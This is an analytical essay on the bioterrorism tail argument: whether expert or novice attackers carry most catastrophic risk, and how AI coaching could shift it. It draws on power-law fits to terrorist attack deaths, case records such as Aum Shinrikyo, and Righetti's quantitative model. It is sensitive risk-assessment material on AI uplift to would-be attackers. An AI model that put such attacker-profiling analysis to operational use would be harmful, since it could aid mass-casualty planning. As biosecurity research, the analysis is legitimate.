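Known cases are also a biased sample. Capable killers attract much more attention than others, which makes them seem more common than they are. But they are harder to catch, which makes them seem rarer. With so few cases, nobody can tell which bias is larger.

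However, motive can produce capability. Amodei notes that the September 11 hijackers put a great deal of time and effort into preparing. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who found that no more than about one in nine Western jihadists who went to fight abroad came back to join a plot at home, but that plots that included them were more likely to kill. Kempkey and colleagues also report that Mexican drug cartels went from 5 armed drone attacks in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People with a strong motive can clearly learn difficult things, but these skills came from repeated practice with weapons that already worked, and a would-be biological attacker has few places to practise.

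Kaufman goes further, arguing that the wish for human extinction is more common among "serious engineering-minded folks" who are willing to follow a moral calculation wherever it leads. Such a belief could keep someone working in secret for years, whereas a grievance might fade. Kaufman gives no figures for how many people hold these views or would act on them. Righetti also differs from Amodei in assuming that, among people able to make a virus, those with laboratory doctorates are more likely to try than those without.

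The strength of the link between capability and intent matters a great deal, whether the link is positive or negative. Suppose a country has 10,000 capable people and one adult in 100,000 would carry out a mass killing if able to. If capability and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If capable people are ten times less likely than others to have the intent, it is 0.01, and if they are ten times more likely, it is 1.

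If AI made a million ordinary people equally capable, the expected number with both ability and intent would be 10 at the ordinary rate of intent. That is 1,000 times the figure for a country where capable people are less inclined to kill. This is what Amodei means by AI breaking the correlation between ability and motive. A negative correlation gives protection only while ability stays scarce.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to this, that people may not use an ability they have. Most lone attackers are disturbed, and many lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with an AI guiding each step. He accepts this but thinks it is "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and ideological terrorists can be patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but expects the danger to build up across millions of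 people over several years.

Intent can also change in response to capability, and none of these calculations allows for that. Downes and Hobbs report that after airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, and the number of civilian deaths ended up much the same. People choose a method partly by judging what is feasible. If AI made a biological attack look feasible, some people who had never considered one might do so, which would mean that some of today's apparent lack of motive comes from the difficulty of an attack. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI planning tools to raise the number of attempts for a similar reason, and to raise the success rate as well. They are less sure that the attacks would be more severe, because physical obstacles would remain.

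The people Kaufman describes are especially hard to study, because they would have no interest in the small attacks that bring most extremists to police attention. One would expect a long period without attacks if no such people exist, but also if a handful exist and cannot yet do what they want. Records of abandoned or failed plots would be more informative, as would surveys of how many skilled people hold extinctionist views and how firmly.

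## How unevenly deaths and attackers' successes have been distributed

The tail argument depends on the worst attacks doing many times more harm than typical ones, and on capable people carrying out most of those worst attacks. Past attacks give good evidence on the first point but poor evidence on the second, because databases record deaths far more completely than what the attackers knew.

### Deaths in terrorist attacks

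*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968, of which about 9,100 killed at least one person. The average deadly attack killed 4.35 people. The deadliest, on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. Among attacks with 12 or more deaths, the frequency of attacks fell with the number of deaths roughly as a power law, and the 2001 attack fitted the same curve as the others.

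Clauset and colleagues describe the curve with a density exponent, which they also write as α. It measures how fast the number of attacks of a given size falls as size grows, while the tail exponent measures how fast the number above a given size falls. The density exponent is always one larger, so their estimate of 2.38 corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.38. Researchers in this field usually quote the density exponent, and α means the density exponent in the formulas below.

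The usual way to estimate α is to ignore the small attacks and use only the n attacks with at least x_min deaths. If x is the number of deaths in each of these,

α = 1 + n ÷ (sum of ln(x ÷ x_min))

An attack far above the threshold adds a lot to the sum and lowers α, which means a heavier tail. The margin of error is about (α − 1) ÷ √n, or 0.06 for the 547 attacks that Clauset and colleagues used. Too low a threshold includes small attacks that follow a different pattern, and too high a threshold excludes useful data, so researchers try many thresholds and keep the one at which the curve fits the data best.

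When α is above 2, it determines how concentrated the deaths are. The share of deaths that falls in the largest fraction p of attacks is

share = p^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

Attacks at least k times the threshold size make up a fraction k^−(α−1) of attacks. They make up a larger fraction of deaths, k^−(α−2), because each attack counts in proportion to its size. Eliminating k from these two expressions gives the formula.

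| α | Share of deaths in the largest 1% of attacks | Share in the largest 10% | Fraction of attacks that accounts for half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 22% | 46% | 1 in 8 |
| 2.4 | 27% | 52% | 1 in 11 |
| 2.3 | 35% | 59% | 1 in 20 |
| 2.2 | 46% | 68% | 1 in 64 |
| 2.1 | 66% | 81% | 1 in 2,000 |

A small error in α greatly changes the estimated concentration of deaths. The largest 1% of attacks cause about a quarter of the deaths if α is 2.4 and two-thirds if it is 2.1. At 2 or below the formula fails, because the average is infinite and the total depends on the largest possible event. The shares in the table are long-run values, and a short record usually shows less concentration because the largest attacks have not happened yet.

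The formula covers only attacks with at least 12 deaths. On the fitted curve, the 547 such attacks would average about 44 deaths each, or 24,000 of the roughly 40,000 deaths in the database. So about 6% of deadly attacks caused about 60% of the deaths. The attack on the World Trade Center alone caused about 7%.

The exponent differs greatly between kinds of attack. Counting the injured as well as the dead, Clauset and colleagues estimated α at 2.51 outside the industrialised countries and 2.02 inside them, where attacks were much rarer but severe ones made up more of the total. At 2.02, the formula gives the largest 1% of attacks about 90% of the casualties. But the margin of error is 0.09, so the share could be nearer 63%, or α could be below 2, in which case the formula would not apply. For chemical and biological attacks α was about 1.5, estimated from only 19 cases. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin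 attack on the Tokyo subway accounted for about 96% of the casualties in that group, although Clauset and colleagues consider the database's figure for it too high.

An average that leaves out the largest event can be very misleading. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, report that Islamist extremists have killed about six people a year in the United States since the attacks of 11 September 2001, far fewer than drown in bathtubs. At that rate, matching the deaths from those attacks would take about 500 years. The average is correct for the years it covers, but it measures the long-run danger only if attacks on that scale have become practically impossible.

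### Whether the largest attack was a fluke

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the one on the World Trade Center had been. They used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, leaving out the World Trade Center attack so that it could not influence the estimate.

They then drew a new list of attacks at random from the real one, allowing repeats, fitted a curve to the largest attacks on it, and used the curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack in the whole period would kill 2,749 people or more. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. This procedure, called a bootstrap, shows how much the estimate depends on which few large attacks happened to occur.

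With a power law fitted from ten deaths upwards, α was 2.4, give or take 0.1. A single deadly attack then had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of reaching 2,749 deaths. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with two other curves. The log-normal describes quantities whose logarithms follow a bell curve, and the stretched exponential falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Both can have heavy tails, but they eventually fall faster than any power law.

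| Curve fitted to the largest attacks | Chance that one deadly attack kills at least 2,749 | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold estimated afresh each time | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

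An event with an 11–35% chance is not extremely unlikely. Clauset and Woodard conclude that the largest attacks may arise from fundamentally the same processes as the smaller ones.

Clauset and Woodard could not tell from their tests which curve was right. The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal, but when they compared the curves only for attacks with at least ten deaths, it fitted as well as the power law. The choice of curve hardly affects the description of past attacks, since all the curves follow the same data, but it matters more the further anyone extrapolates. The second-largest attack in the data, coordinated truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500 people. At 2,749 deaths, the power law with a fixed threshold gives three times the probability that the log-normal does, and the gap widens for larger attacks.

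The ranges in the last column may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, ran Clauset and Woodard's code on artificial data with a known right answer. A 90% range should contain the true chance of a catastrophic attack in 90% of trials. It roughly did so in four of their six set-ups, but in the other two it did so in only 64% and 71% of trials. In one of those two, the code tended to fit a heavier tail than the real one. Cui and colleagues are also wary of treating the deaths in each attack as an independent draw from a distribution that never changes.

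### Extrapolating to biological attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolate much further. One of their three estimates of the risk of human extinction from biological weapons uses what they call a "naive" power law. They take a tail exponent of 0.5 from earlier studies of chemical and biological terrorism, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 0.000014. Assuming one attack a year, and that one in ten attacks on that scale would cause extinction, they get an annual risk of about 1.4 in a million.

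This number depends almost entirely on the exponent. Clauset and colleagues had obtained the same value for chemical and biological attacks (a density exponent of 1.5, equivalent to a tail exponent of 0.5), but from only 19 cases, with the injured included and a margin of error of 0.2. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people would be about 1 in 6 million if the tail exponent were 0.7, and about 1 in 800 if it were 0.3. An ordinary amount of statistical error therefore changes the estimate more than 7,000-fold.

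The curve also fits the biological record badly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie base their rate of one attack a year partly on a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and they note that such lists include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. Only one of the 42 killed anyone, and it killed five people. If 42 attacks had followed the assumed curve, about 13 would have killed more than ten people and about four more than 100.

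The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for any of their figures, and that power-law estimates of this kind face substantial difficulties. Thorstad adds that their figures are still far lower than those of leading members of the effective altruism movement. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law figure comes to roughly 1 in 9,000 when added up over about 80 years, though Ord's estimate covers a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

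Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their models as a way to compare orders of magnitude, and warn that the true risk could be many orders of magnitude away from their estimates. They argue that this uncertainty is not reassuring, because when an estimated probability is tiny, a chance that the estimate is badly wrong usually raises the overall risk. They add that historical data leave out what they see as the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons easier to build.

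If technology changes who can attack and with what, that is a reason to worry, but it also weakens the case for extrapolating, because the old curve no longer describes the new attacks. The power law also adds no evidence that attacks thousands of times larger than any on record are feasible, since applying it to them assumes that the curve continues that far.

### What attack sizes leave out about the attackers

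Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their method doesn't account for who carried out the attacks. In their model, every deadly attack has the same small chance of becoming a catastrophe, so the risk depends mostly on the number of attacks. They forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021 if the world continued to see about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 4–12% chance with 400 a year. If the model were literally true, a thousand ordinary attackers would add as much risk of catastrophe as a thousand capable ones, and the tail argument would be wrong to single out capable attackers.

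The equal chance is an assumption, though, and Clauset and Woodard suggest that information about organisations' capabilities might improve the estimates. They also report some evidence that supports the assumption. Earlier research found that the power-law pattern did not depend on a terrorist organisation's size, age or experience. And the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8% even as the annual number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006.

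The 2007 paper, by contrast, found that small attacks had become more common in recent years, while the frequency of severe ones had hardly changed. One would expect this if the additional attackers were less capable than the established ones. But the two papers define a severe attack differently, and the database began to include many more domestic attacks in 1998, so the comparison does not settle the question.

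A single smooth curve could also combine two or more kinds of attacker. Clauset and Woodard suspect that a slight bend in their data comes from pooling different kinds of local event. The curve may also have nothing to do with individual talent. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) derives a power law with α = 2.5, very close to the measured value, from terrorist cells merging and breaking up over time, without requiring exceptional people.

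The political and economic conditions that make attacks frequent do little to explain why a few are so deadly. Clauset and colleagues took an existing statistical model that explains how many attacks countries suffer based on these conditions, and used it to predict deaths. Its highest prediction for any attack was below ten, so an analyst who relied on it would have expected no large attacks.

### Losses from data breaches

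Thefts and leaks of personal data show the same unevenness. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 US data breaches that had become public since 2005. The sizes ranged over eight orders of magnitude. Of more than 20 curves they tried, only the log-normal passed their test, and the largest breaches still strayed from it. They found no growth in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years, although news reports had suggested a rapid increase. With a tail this heavy, a few huge breaches can push up the average for any one year.

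Using newer data, however, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the largest hacks had been growing, and significantly faster than moderate ones. For hacks since 2014, a log-normal curve and a power law with an upper limit fitted equally well. An upper limit makes sense because nobody can steal more records than exist.

An earlier paper, Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), found an even heavier tail, with an exponent of 0.7 for identities lost per event. That is too low for the concentration formula to apply. With an exponent this low, total identities lost grow faster than the number of events, so ten times as many events would typically lead to roughly 27 times the loss. Financial losses are also very uneven. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), which covers losses from 2008 to 2020, found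 that the mean loss from 719 malicious data breaches was about 47 times the median.

However, much of this unevenness seems to come from the sizes of the victims. Edwards and colleagues suspect that the size of a breach follows the size of the company, since larger companies hold more records and company sizes are themselves log-normal. Maillart and Sornette also attribute their exponent to the sizes of the organisations that lost data. Accidents also have heavy tails. Edwards and colleagues found that breaches caused by negligence, such as a lost laptop, were skewed even further towards very large sizes than malicious ones. In the 2021 study, the mean loss from unintentional disclosure was about 13 times the median.

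So harm can have a heavy tail even without an attacker. Highly skilled hackers may still choose the victims with the most data, but breach data rarely include the hacker's skill. They also measure harm in records and money, so they are of little use for understanding attacks meant to shut down a hospital or a power grid.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The size of an attack does not show who carried it out, so the best evidence about capable attackers comes from individual cases, and there are few such cases.

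Aum Shinrikyo, active from 1984 to 1995, had an estimated $1 billion and several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Ord attributes 22 deaths and thousands of injuries to the group's attacks with sarin and VX, another nerve agent. The group's efforts to make a biological weapon failed.

Sceptics can reasonably point out that Aum achieved little despite its large resources. The truck bombings at Sinjar killed more than 20 times as many people in one day, with a conventional weapon. Aum's record is also a problem for the tail argument's claim that skill at one barrier carries over to the others, because Aum overcame the barriers to a chemical attack but not those to a biological one.

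But Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that a single attack by this group caused the vast majority of Japan's terrorism injuries over several decades. Nobody could have inferred that from an average across Japanese extremist groups. The cult also kept trying after its failures, switching between kinds of weapon, which is the persistence expected of capable attackers in the tail argument.

Analysts also disagree about what Aum wanted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction, and Ord writes that it wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says the research record clearly shows that this is false. If he is right, the best-known example of a group able and willing to attempt extinction did not want it and had only some of the means. The other groups that Millett and Snyder-Beattie name had the will but lacked the means. R.I.S.E. planned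 to protect nature by destroying most of humanity, and the Gaia Liberation Front called for human extinction using engineered viruses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that no non-state group has yet had the capabilities needed for a catastrophic biological attack.

Of the 42 incidents on the bioterrorism list, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. They infected 17 people by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's count. A separate list of 24 biological crimes committed between 1990 and 2015 without a political motive includes one death.

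If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the first list shows the pattern that a long series of barriers would produce: many attempts by unskilled people that killed nobody, and one by someone with years of training and legitimate access. But this is a single case, and Ivins died before any court could test the evidence. The number of deaths supports the sceptics' view, since the person with the best training and access on the list killed five people, though the sender probably did not want thousands of deaths.

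### The record of attempts

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a larger set of cases in its database of attempts by non-state groups and individuals to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The database includes failed and abandoned plots but leaves out purely criminal cases. *Pick Your POICN* introduced the database with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, put the total at 593 after researchers added newer events and older ones they had missed.

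Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. These killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845 over 35 years. Only 65 are known to have killed anyone, though the number of deaths is unknown for 28 others. More than four-fifths of the attacks involved chemicals, and only 28 involved biological agents. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living organism and cannot spread from person to person.

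Binder concludes that the attackers generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. Binder also found that sophisticated work with biological agents was extremely rare and occurred only in criminal cases involving insiders. Both findings fit the barrier argument, but the one about insiders also fits the claim that the few people who make substantial progress are unusually well placed.

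The attacks came in bursts, and Binder links the main ones to particular organisations. Aum Shinrikyo caused the surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq the one in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, the one between 2014 and 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency. So a few organisations carried out a large share of the attacks, and most of them stood out more for having territory, money and a war to fight than for scientific expertise. Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist groups, which they could use to develop better weapons.

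Binder identifies 32 plots that the plotters gave up, and in 12 of these cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. This supports Olvera's view that people who want to kill will usually turn to an easier weapon. But plotters can also switch from conventional weapons to chemical ones. In 2017, a Sydney cell that took direction from Islamic State dropped a chemical plan in favour of a bomb on an aircraft, then returned to chemicals when the bomb plot failed. The authorities stopped the cell before it could attack.

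START also keeps a database of individuals, which comes closest to showing how capable the attackers were. It covers 541 people, including ordinary criminals, and Binder could find the level of education of only 148 of them. Of these, 54 had some postgraduate education, which is at least about 10% of the whole group, compared with the 1% of attackers who are capable in the five-barrier example. But postgraduate study is a loose measure of capability, and the 148 are not a random sample, because newspapers are more likely to mention a suspect's degree if it is in science.

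A small number of attackers in that database caused many deaths, but they don't fit the tail argument well because most of them did not have much training. Twelve people carried out attacks that killed five or more people each, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives. One is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder judges that the other eleven probably did not.

START's newer database of purely criminal cases lists 71 events, most of them between 2014 and 2023, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Binder notes that some of the largest casualty counts came from ignorance of the consequences or indifference to them, and that insiders were involved relatively often. For attacks of this size, access and carelessness may matter as much as skill. The twelve deadliest individuals killed an average of about 17 people each. The attacks that most worry defenders of the tail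 argument would kill thousands of times more, so these individuals' lack of training is weak evidence about who could carry out one of those attacks.

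## A worked estimate of who carries the risk, before and after AI

Nobody has yet caused an epidemic in an act of terrorism, so past cases cannot show what kind of person would succeed. Righetti, writing for the research organisation GovAI, estimates this for lone attackers, meaning one to five people who do not take orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. The estimate counts only outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It adds the risk from a small group of experts to the risk from a huge group of novices, so readers can check which group contributes more and how easily that could change.

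### Six factors and three groups

The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people × chance of laboratory success × chance of operational success × attempts per person per year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The three groups are people with doctorates in hands-on laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. All three include only people who could afford the equipment. The figures below are the point estimates from the summary table, followed in brackets by the 90% ranges from the detailed tables.

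| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 67% (40–100%) | 33% (10–70%) | 33% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
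| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same |

The number of people is the best-supported figure. Righetti starts from US degree statistics, discounts older graduates whose skills may be out of date, removes people who could not spend between $10,000 and $100,000, and multiplies by about four to cover the rest of the world.

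Laboratory success is the chance that someone could make a known virus in a working laboratory with no police to worry about. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the numerical evidence. It surveyed 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Their median answers imply about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put highly skilled people at 55–75% and novices at 0–5%. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that variable biological data and tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline from which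 to measure AI uplift.

Operational success covers the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including getting materials and avoiding the police. Righetti raises this figure for novices because those who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually able or determined. Multiplying average pass rates is misleading because it ignores this link between passing one barrier and passing the next.

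The estimated rate of attempts has the weakest support. Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with plots against US presidents, mass shootings, suicides by airline pilots and recorded attempts to use biological agents, and guesses how much rarer it is. The survey answers ranged so widely that Righetti gave them less weight than these comparisons.

One of the comparisons also seems to contain a mistake. The main text gives 32 plots against presidents per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix starts from the same 32 plots but gives a rate of one per 400 million person-years, or about 0.0025 per million. It then arrives at an overall rate of one serious attempt per billion people per year, a thirtieth of the rate the model uses for graduates. If every group's rate is thirty times too high, the total risk is too, but each group's share of it stays the same.

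### Who carries the risk today

Multiplying the first five factors gives the yearly chance that each group causes an epidemic. For PhDs, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 is about 20,000 people who could do it. At 0.3 attempts per million people, that makes 0.006 capable attempts a year. One in five of those becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance is 0.12%.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of an epidemic per year | Share of the risk |
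|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 0.12% | 70% |
| STEM graduates | 0.6 | 0.04% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 2 | 0.01% | 8% |
| Total | 2.6 | 0.17% | |

The attempts column is an addition to Righetti's model. It assumes that people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed. Its figures are far higher than the number of attempts on public record, though Righetti believes that record misses most attempts. On these figures, PhDs make fewer than 2% of the attempts and cause 70% of the epidemics. This matches what the tail argument predicts, although the model was not designed to support that argument.

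The average PhD is 20 times as likely as the average graduate to succeed in the laboratory, twice as likely to get past the practical obstacles, and 10 times as likely to try, which makes the PhD about 400 times as dangerous. There are about 133 graduates for every PhD, so PhDs as a group carry about three times the graduates' risk.

If PhDs were just as likely as graduates to attempt an attack, rather than ten times as likely, a PhD would be only 40 times as dangerous as a graduate, and the PhDs' share of the risk would fall from 70% to 19%. Righetti assumes the tenfold difference because PhDs know the option exists and have a better chance of success. But four of the model's 11 reviewers thought that people with technical training were less likely than others to turn to terrorism, while two argued the opposite. The PhDs' share would also be lower if Amodei is right that ability and motive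 tend not to go together. The conclusion that experts account for most of the risk today therefore depends on the difference in attempts, which is the factor with the least evidence.

### If AI becomes a good coach

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti calls such a system a laboratory and operations coach, and estimates its risk without safeguards. The mid-2025 trial of novices found no gain of this kind, so the scenario describes a possible future system.

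Righetti estimates that such a coach would raise laboratory success from 20% to 40% for PhDs, from 1% to 11% for graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. The rate of attempts stays the same for PhDs but doubles for the other two groups, because more people might try something that looks feasible. Operational success does not change. AI would help with planning, but the people who got through the laboratory would be less exceptional, and Righetti assumes that these effects roughly cancel.

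| | Chance of an epidemic per year | Share of the risk | Increase over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.24% | 18% | 2 times |
| STEM graduates | 0.87% | 63% | 22 times |
| Everyone else | 0.26% | 19% | 20 times |
| Total | 1.38% | | 8 times |

In this model, AI doubles the risk from PhDs, but their share of the total falls from 70% to 18%. The average PhD is now only about 37 times as dangerous as the average graduate, and there are still 133 graduates for every PhD. Novices therefore account for most of the risk after AI, and about 90% of the added risk comes from people without a biology PhD.

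With the other figures unchanged, graduates would pose as much risk as PhDs once about 3% of them could succeed in the laboratory, well short of 11%. The threshold is also 3% in the AI scenario, because PhDs' success rate and graduates' attempts both double. Righetti's range for graduates today is 0.1% to 4%, so they may already pose more risk than PhDs. The change would be easy to miss in a trial. Righetti describes one with 100 participants, and if half of them used AI, a rise from 1% to 3% would mean one extra success.

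Novices gain so much in the scenario because two factors rise together. When Righetti raises only graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, the estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raises only their rate of attempts, to one per million, it stays below 33,000. Raising both pushes it above 100,000. Three reviewers declined to raise the rate of attempts, and one called the change too speculative. If the rate stays at today's level, the total is about 0.8% and PhDs account for 30% of it.

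### The few novices who persist

Treating graduates as one group hides large differences between them. Righetti estimates that about half of the remaining attackers give up each time the months worked double. Of those who put in at least one month, about a third work for three months and 8% for a year. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1, so in the model, capability is heavy-tailed within each group and also differs between groups.

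The evidence for this curve is thin but varied. The researcher Rose Hadshar used public reports to estimate how long 27 past plots had lasted. At least 23% of the 13 plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons lasted a year, compared with at least 7% of the 14 lone-attacker plots, which mostly involved explosives. Police ended many of these plots, so some plotters would have gone on for longer, but people who gave up after a few weeks probably never appeared in any report. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how quickly people abandon diets, online courses and New Year's resolutions. Between 2% and 30% of those who start a plot might work on it for a year.

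Persistence matters because forecasters expect success to take time. The table combines Righetti's curve with the median forecast for STEM graduates in the survey by Williams and colleagues.

| Time before giving up | Share of those who start | Chance of success | Contribution to the group's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
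| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |

The contributions add up to about 1%, Righetti's figure for graduates. On this rough calculation, the 8% who work for at least a year account for 58% of the successes. Righetti's own calculation gives 63% for this group, and 85% for those who work at least six months. If the same share holds for the later steps, biology PhDs and the most persistent graduates together account for about 84% of today's risk.

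AI could make this inner tail less important. In one of Righetti's examples, ten people are willing to work for one month, and two of them would work for three. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8, and the two persistent people account for more than half of it. If AI lets everyone fit three attempts into one month, the expected number rises to 5 and the two persistent people account for a fifth. An AI that speeds up the work therefore mainly helps people who would otherwise have given up. An AI that only helps people who have already worked for a year would instead increase the share of successes that come from the most persistent.

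The persistence curve also suggests that the 11% figure may be too high. Participants in the imagined trial have a laboratory, money and a reason to stay for three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of real attackers would work that long. If AI adds 10 points for those who do and nothing for those who stop earlier, graduates' success rate rises to about 4%, not 11%. Applying the same discount to everyone else cuts the total risk from 1.38% to about 0.7%, with PhDs carrying 36% of it and graduates 49%. The true risk could lie between the two estimates, since AI might also persuade people to keep going, and those who work longer than three months might gain more than 10 points.

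### Checking the totals

Righetti reports a yearly risk of 0.15% today and 1.05% with the AI coach. Multiplying the summary figures gives somewhat higher risks of 0.17% and 1.38%. The reported risks are medians from 100,000 runs of the model, each drawing every factor at random from its range, so they need not match these products exactly. But part of the gap comes from inconsistent figures for operational success among people without a PhD, which is given as 50% in the discussion, 33% in the summary table and 26% in the detailed tables.

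| Operational success without a PhD | Risk today | PhDs' share | Risk with AI coach | PhDs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20% | 60% | 1.96% | 12% |
| 33% | 0.17% | 70% | 1.38% | 18% |
| 26% | 0.16% | 74% | 1.14% | 21% |

The shift from experts to novices appears in every row. The same factor is also mislabelled, which could distort the result more. In the summary table Righetti describes it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but elsewhere calls it a success rate and uses it as one. Righetti clearly meant a success rate, since the text explains why PhDs should find these obstacles easier. Anyone who took the label literally would get almost the same total for today, 0.17%, but would put the PhDs' share at 36% and conclude that graduates already carried the most risk.

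### Reviewers and deaths

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. They disagreed widely, and for some factors one person's range did not overlap with another's. Their medians were close to Righetti's, though lower for the AI scenario.

| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
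| Chance of an epidemic per year, AI coach | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, today | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Deaths per year, AI coach | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasons before making their own. Participants in the larger survey had not seen the model, and their median estimates rose from about 0.3% to about 2% for a similar improvement in AI. However, those estimates also included epidemics that start with laboratory accidents.

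The six experts, taken separately, expected the AI coach to triple the chance of an epidemic, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but to raise yearly deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000. Righetti's figures for deaths rise sevenfold.

The deaths in the table are also medians, and this matters more for deaths than for probabilities. Multiplying the summary figures gives 4,300 deaths a year today and 34,000 with the AI coach, both more than twice the medians Righetti reports. The main reason for the gap is that the summary figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is roughly the average of a very skewed range, in which the typical epidemic kills about 1 million. The medians therefore understate the expected harm. If the simulated deaths are roughly log-normal, as their ranges suggest, the average is about four times the median, or around 8,000 deaths a year today and nearly 60,000 with the AI coach.

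The estimate of deaths per epidemic comes from natural outbreaks, whose death tolls are also heavy-tailed. Most of the studies Righetti uses imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify a virus likely to spread as COVID-19 did. The number of people able to carry out an attack stays the same, and the reported chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3% a year. But estimated deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mostly because Righetti raises the average death toll of an epidemic to 10 million and the upper end of the range to 100 million.

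### Numbers against skill

Participants in an online forum have argued about the same question with rounder numbers. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions if they could. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. On this argument, novice uplift matters more because there are 1,500 times as many potential novices, which may outweigh the experts' better chance of success.

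The reply accepted the head count but disputed the timing. A model good enough to guide a complete beginner must already have helped people with partial training past their obstacles, so anyone who waits for studies to show novice uplift will miss the period when expert uplift became dangerous. The reply also cited Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the anthrax letters as evidence that experts with the intent to kill exist, and predicted that they would do more harm per attempt.

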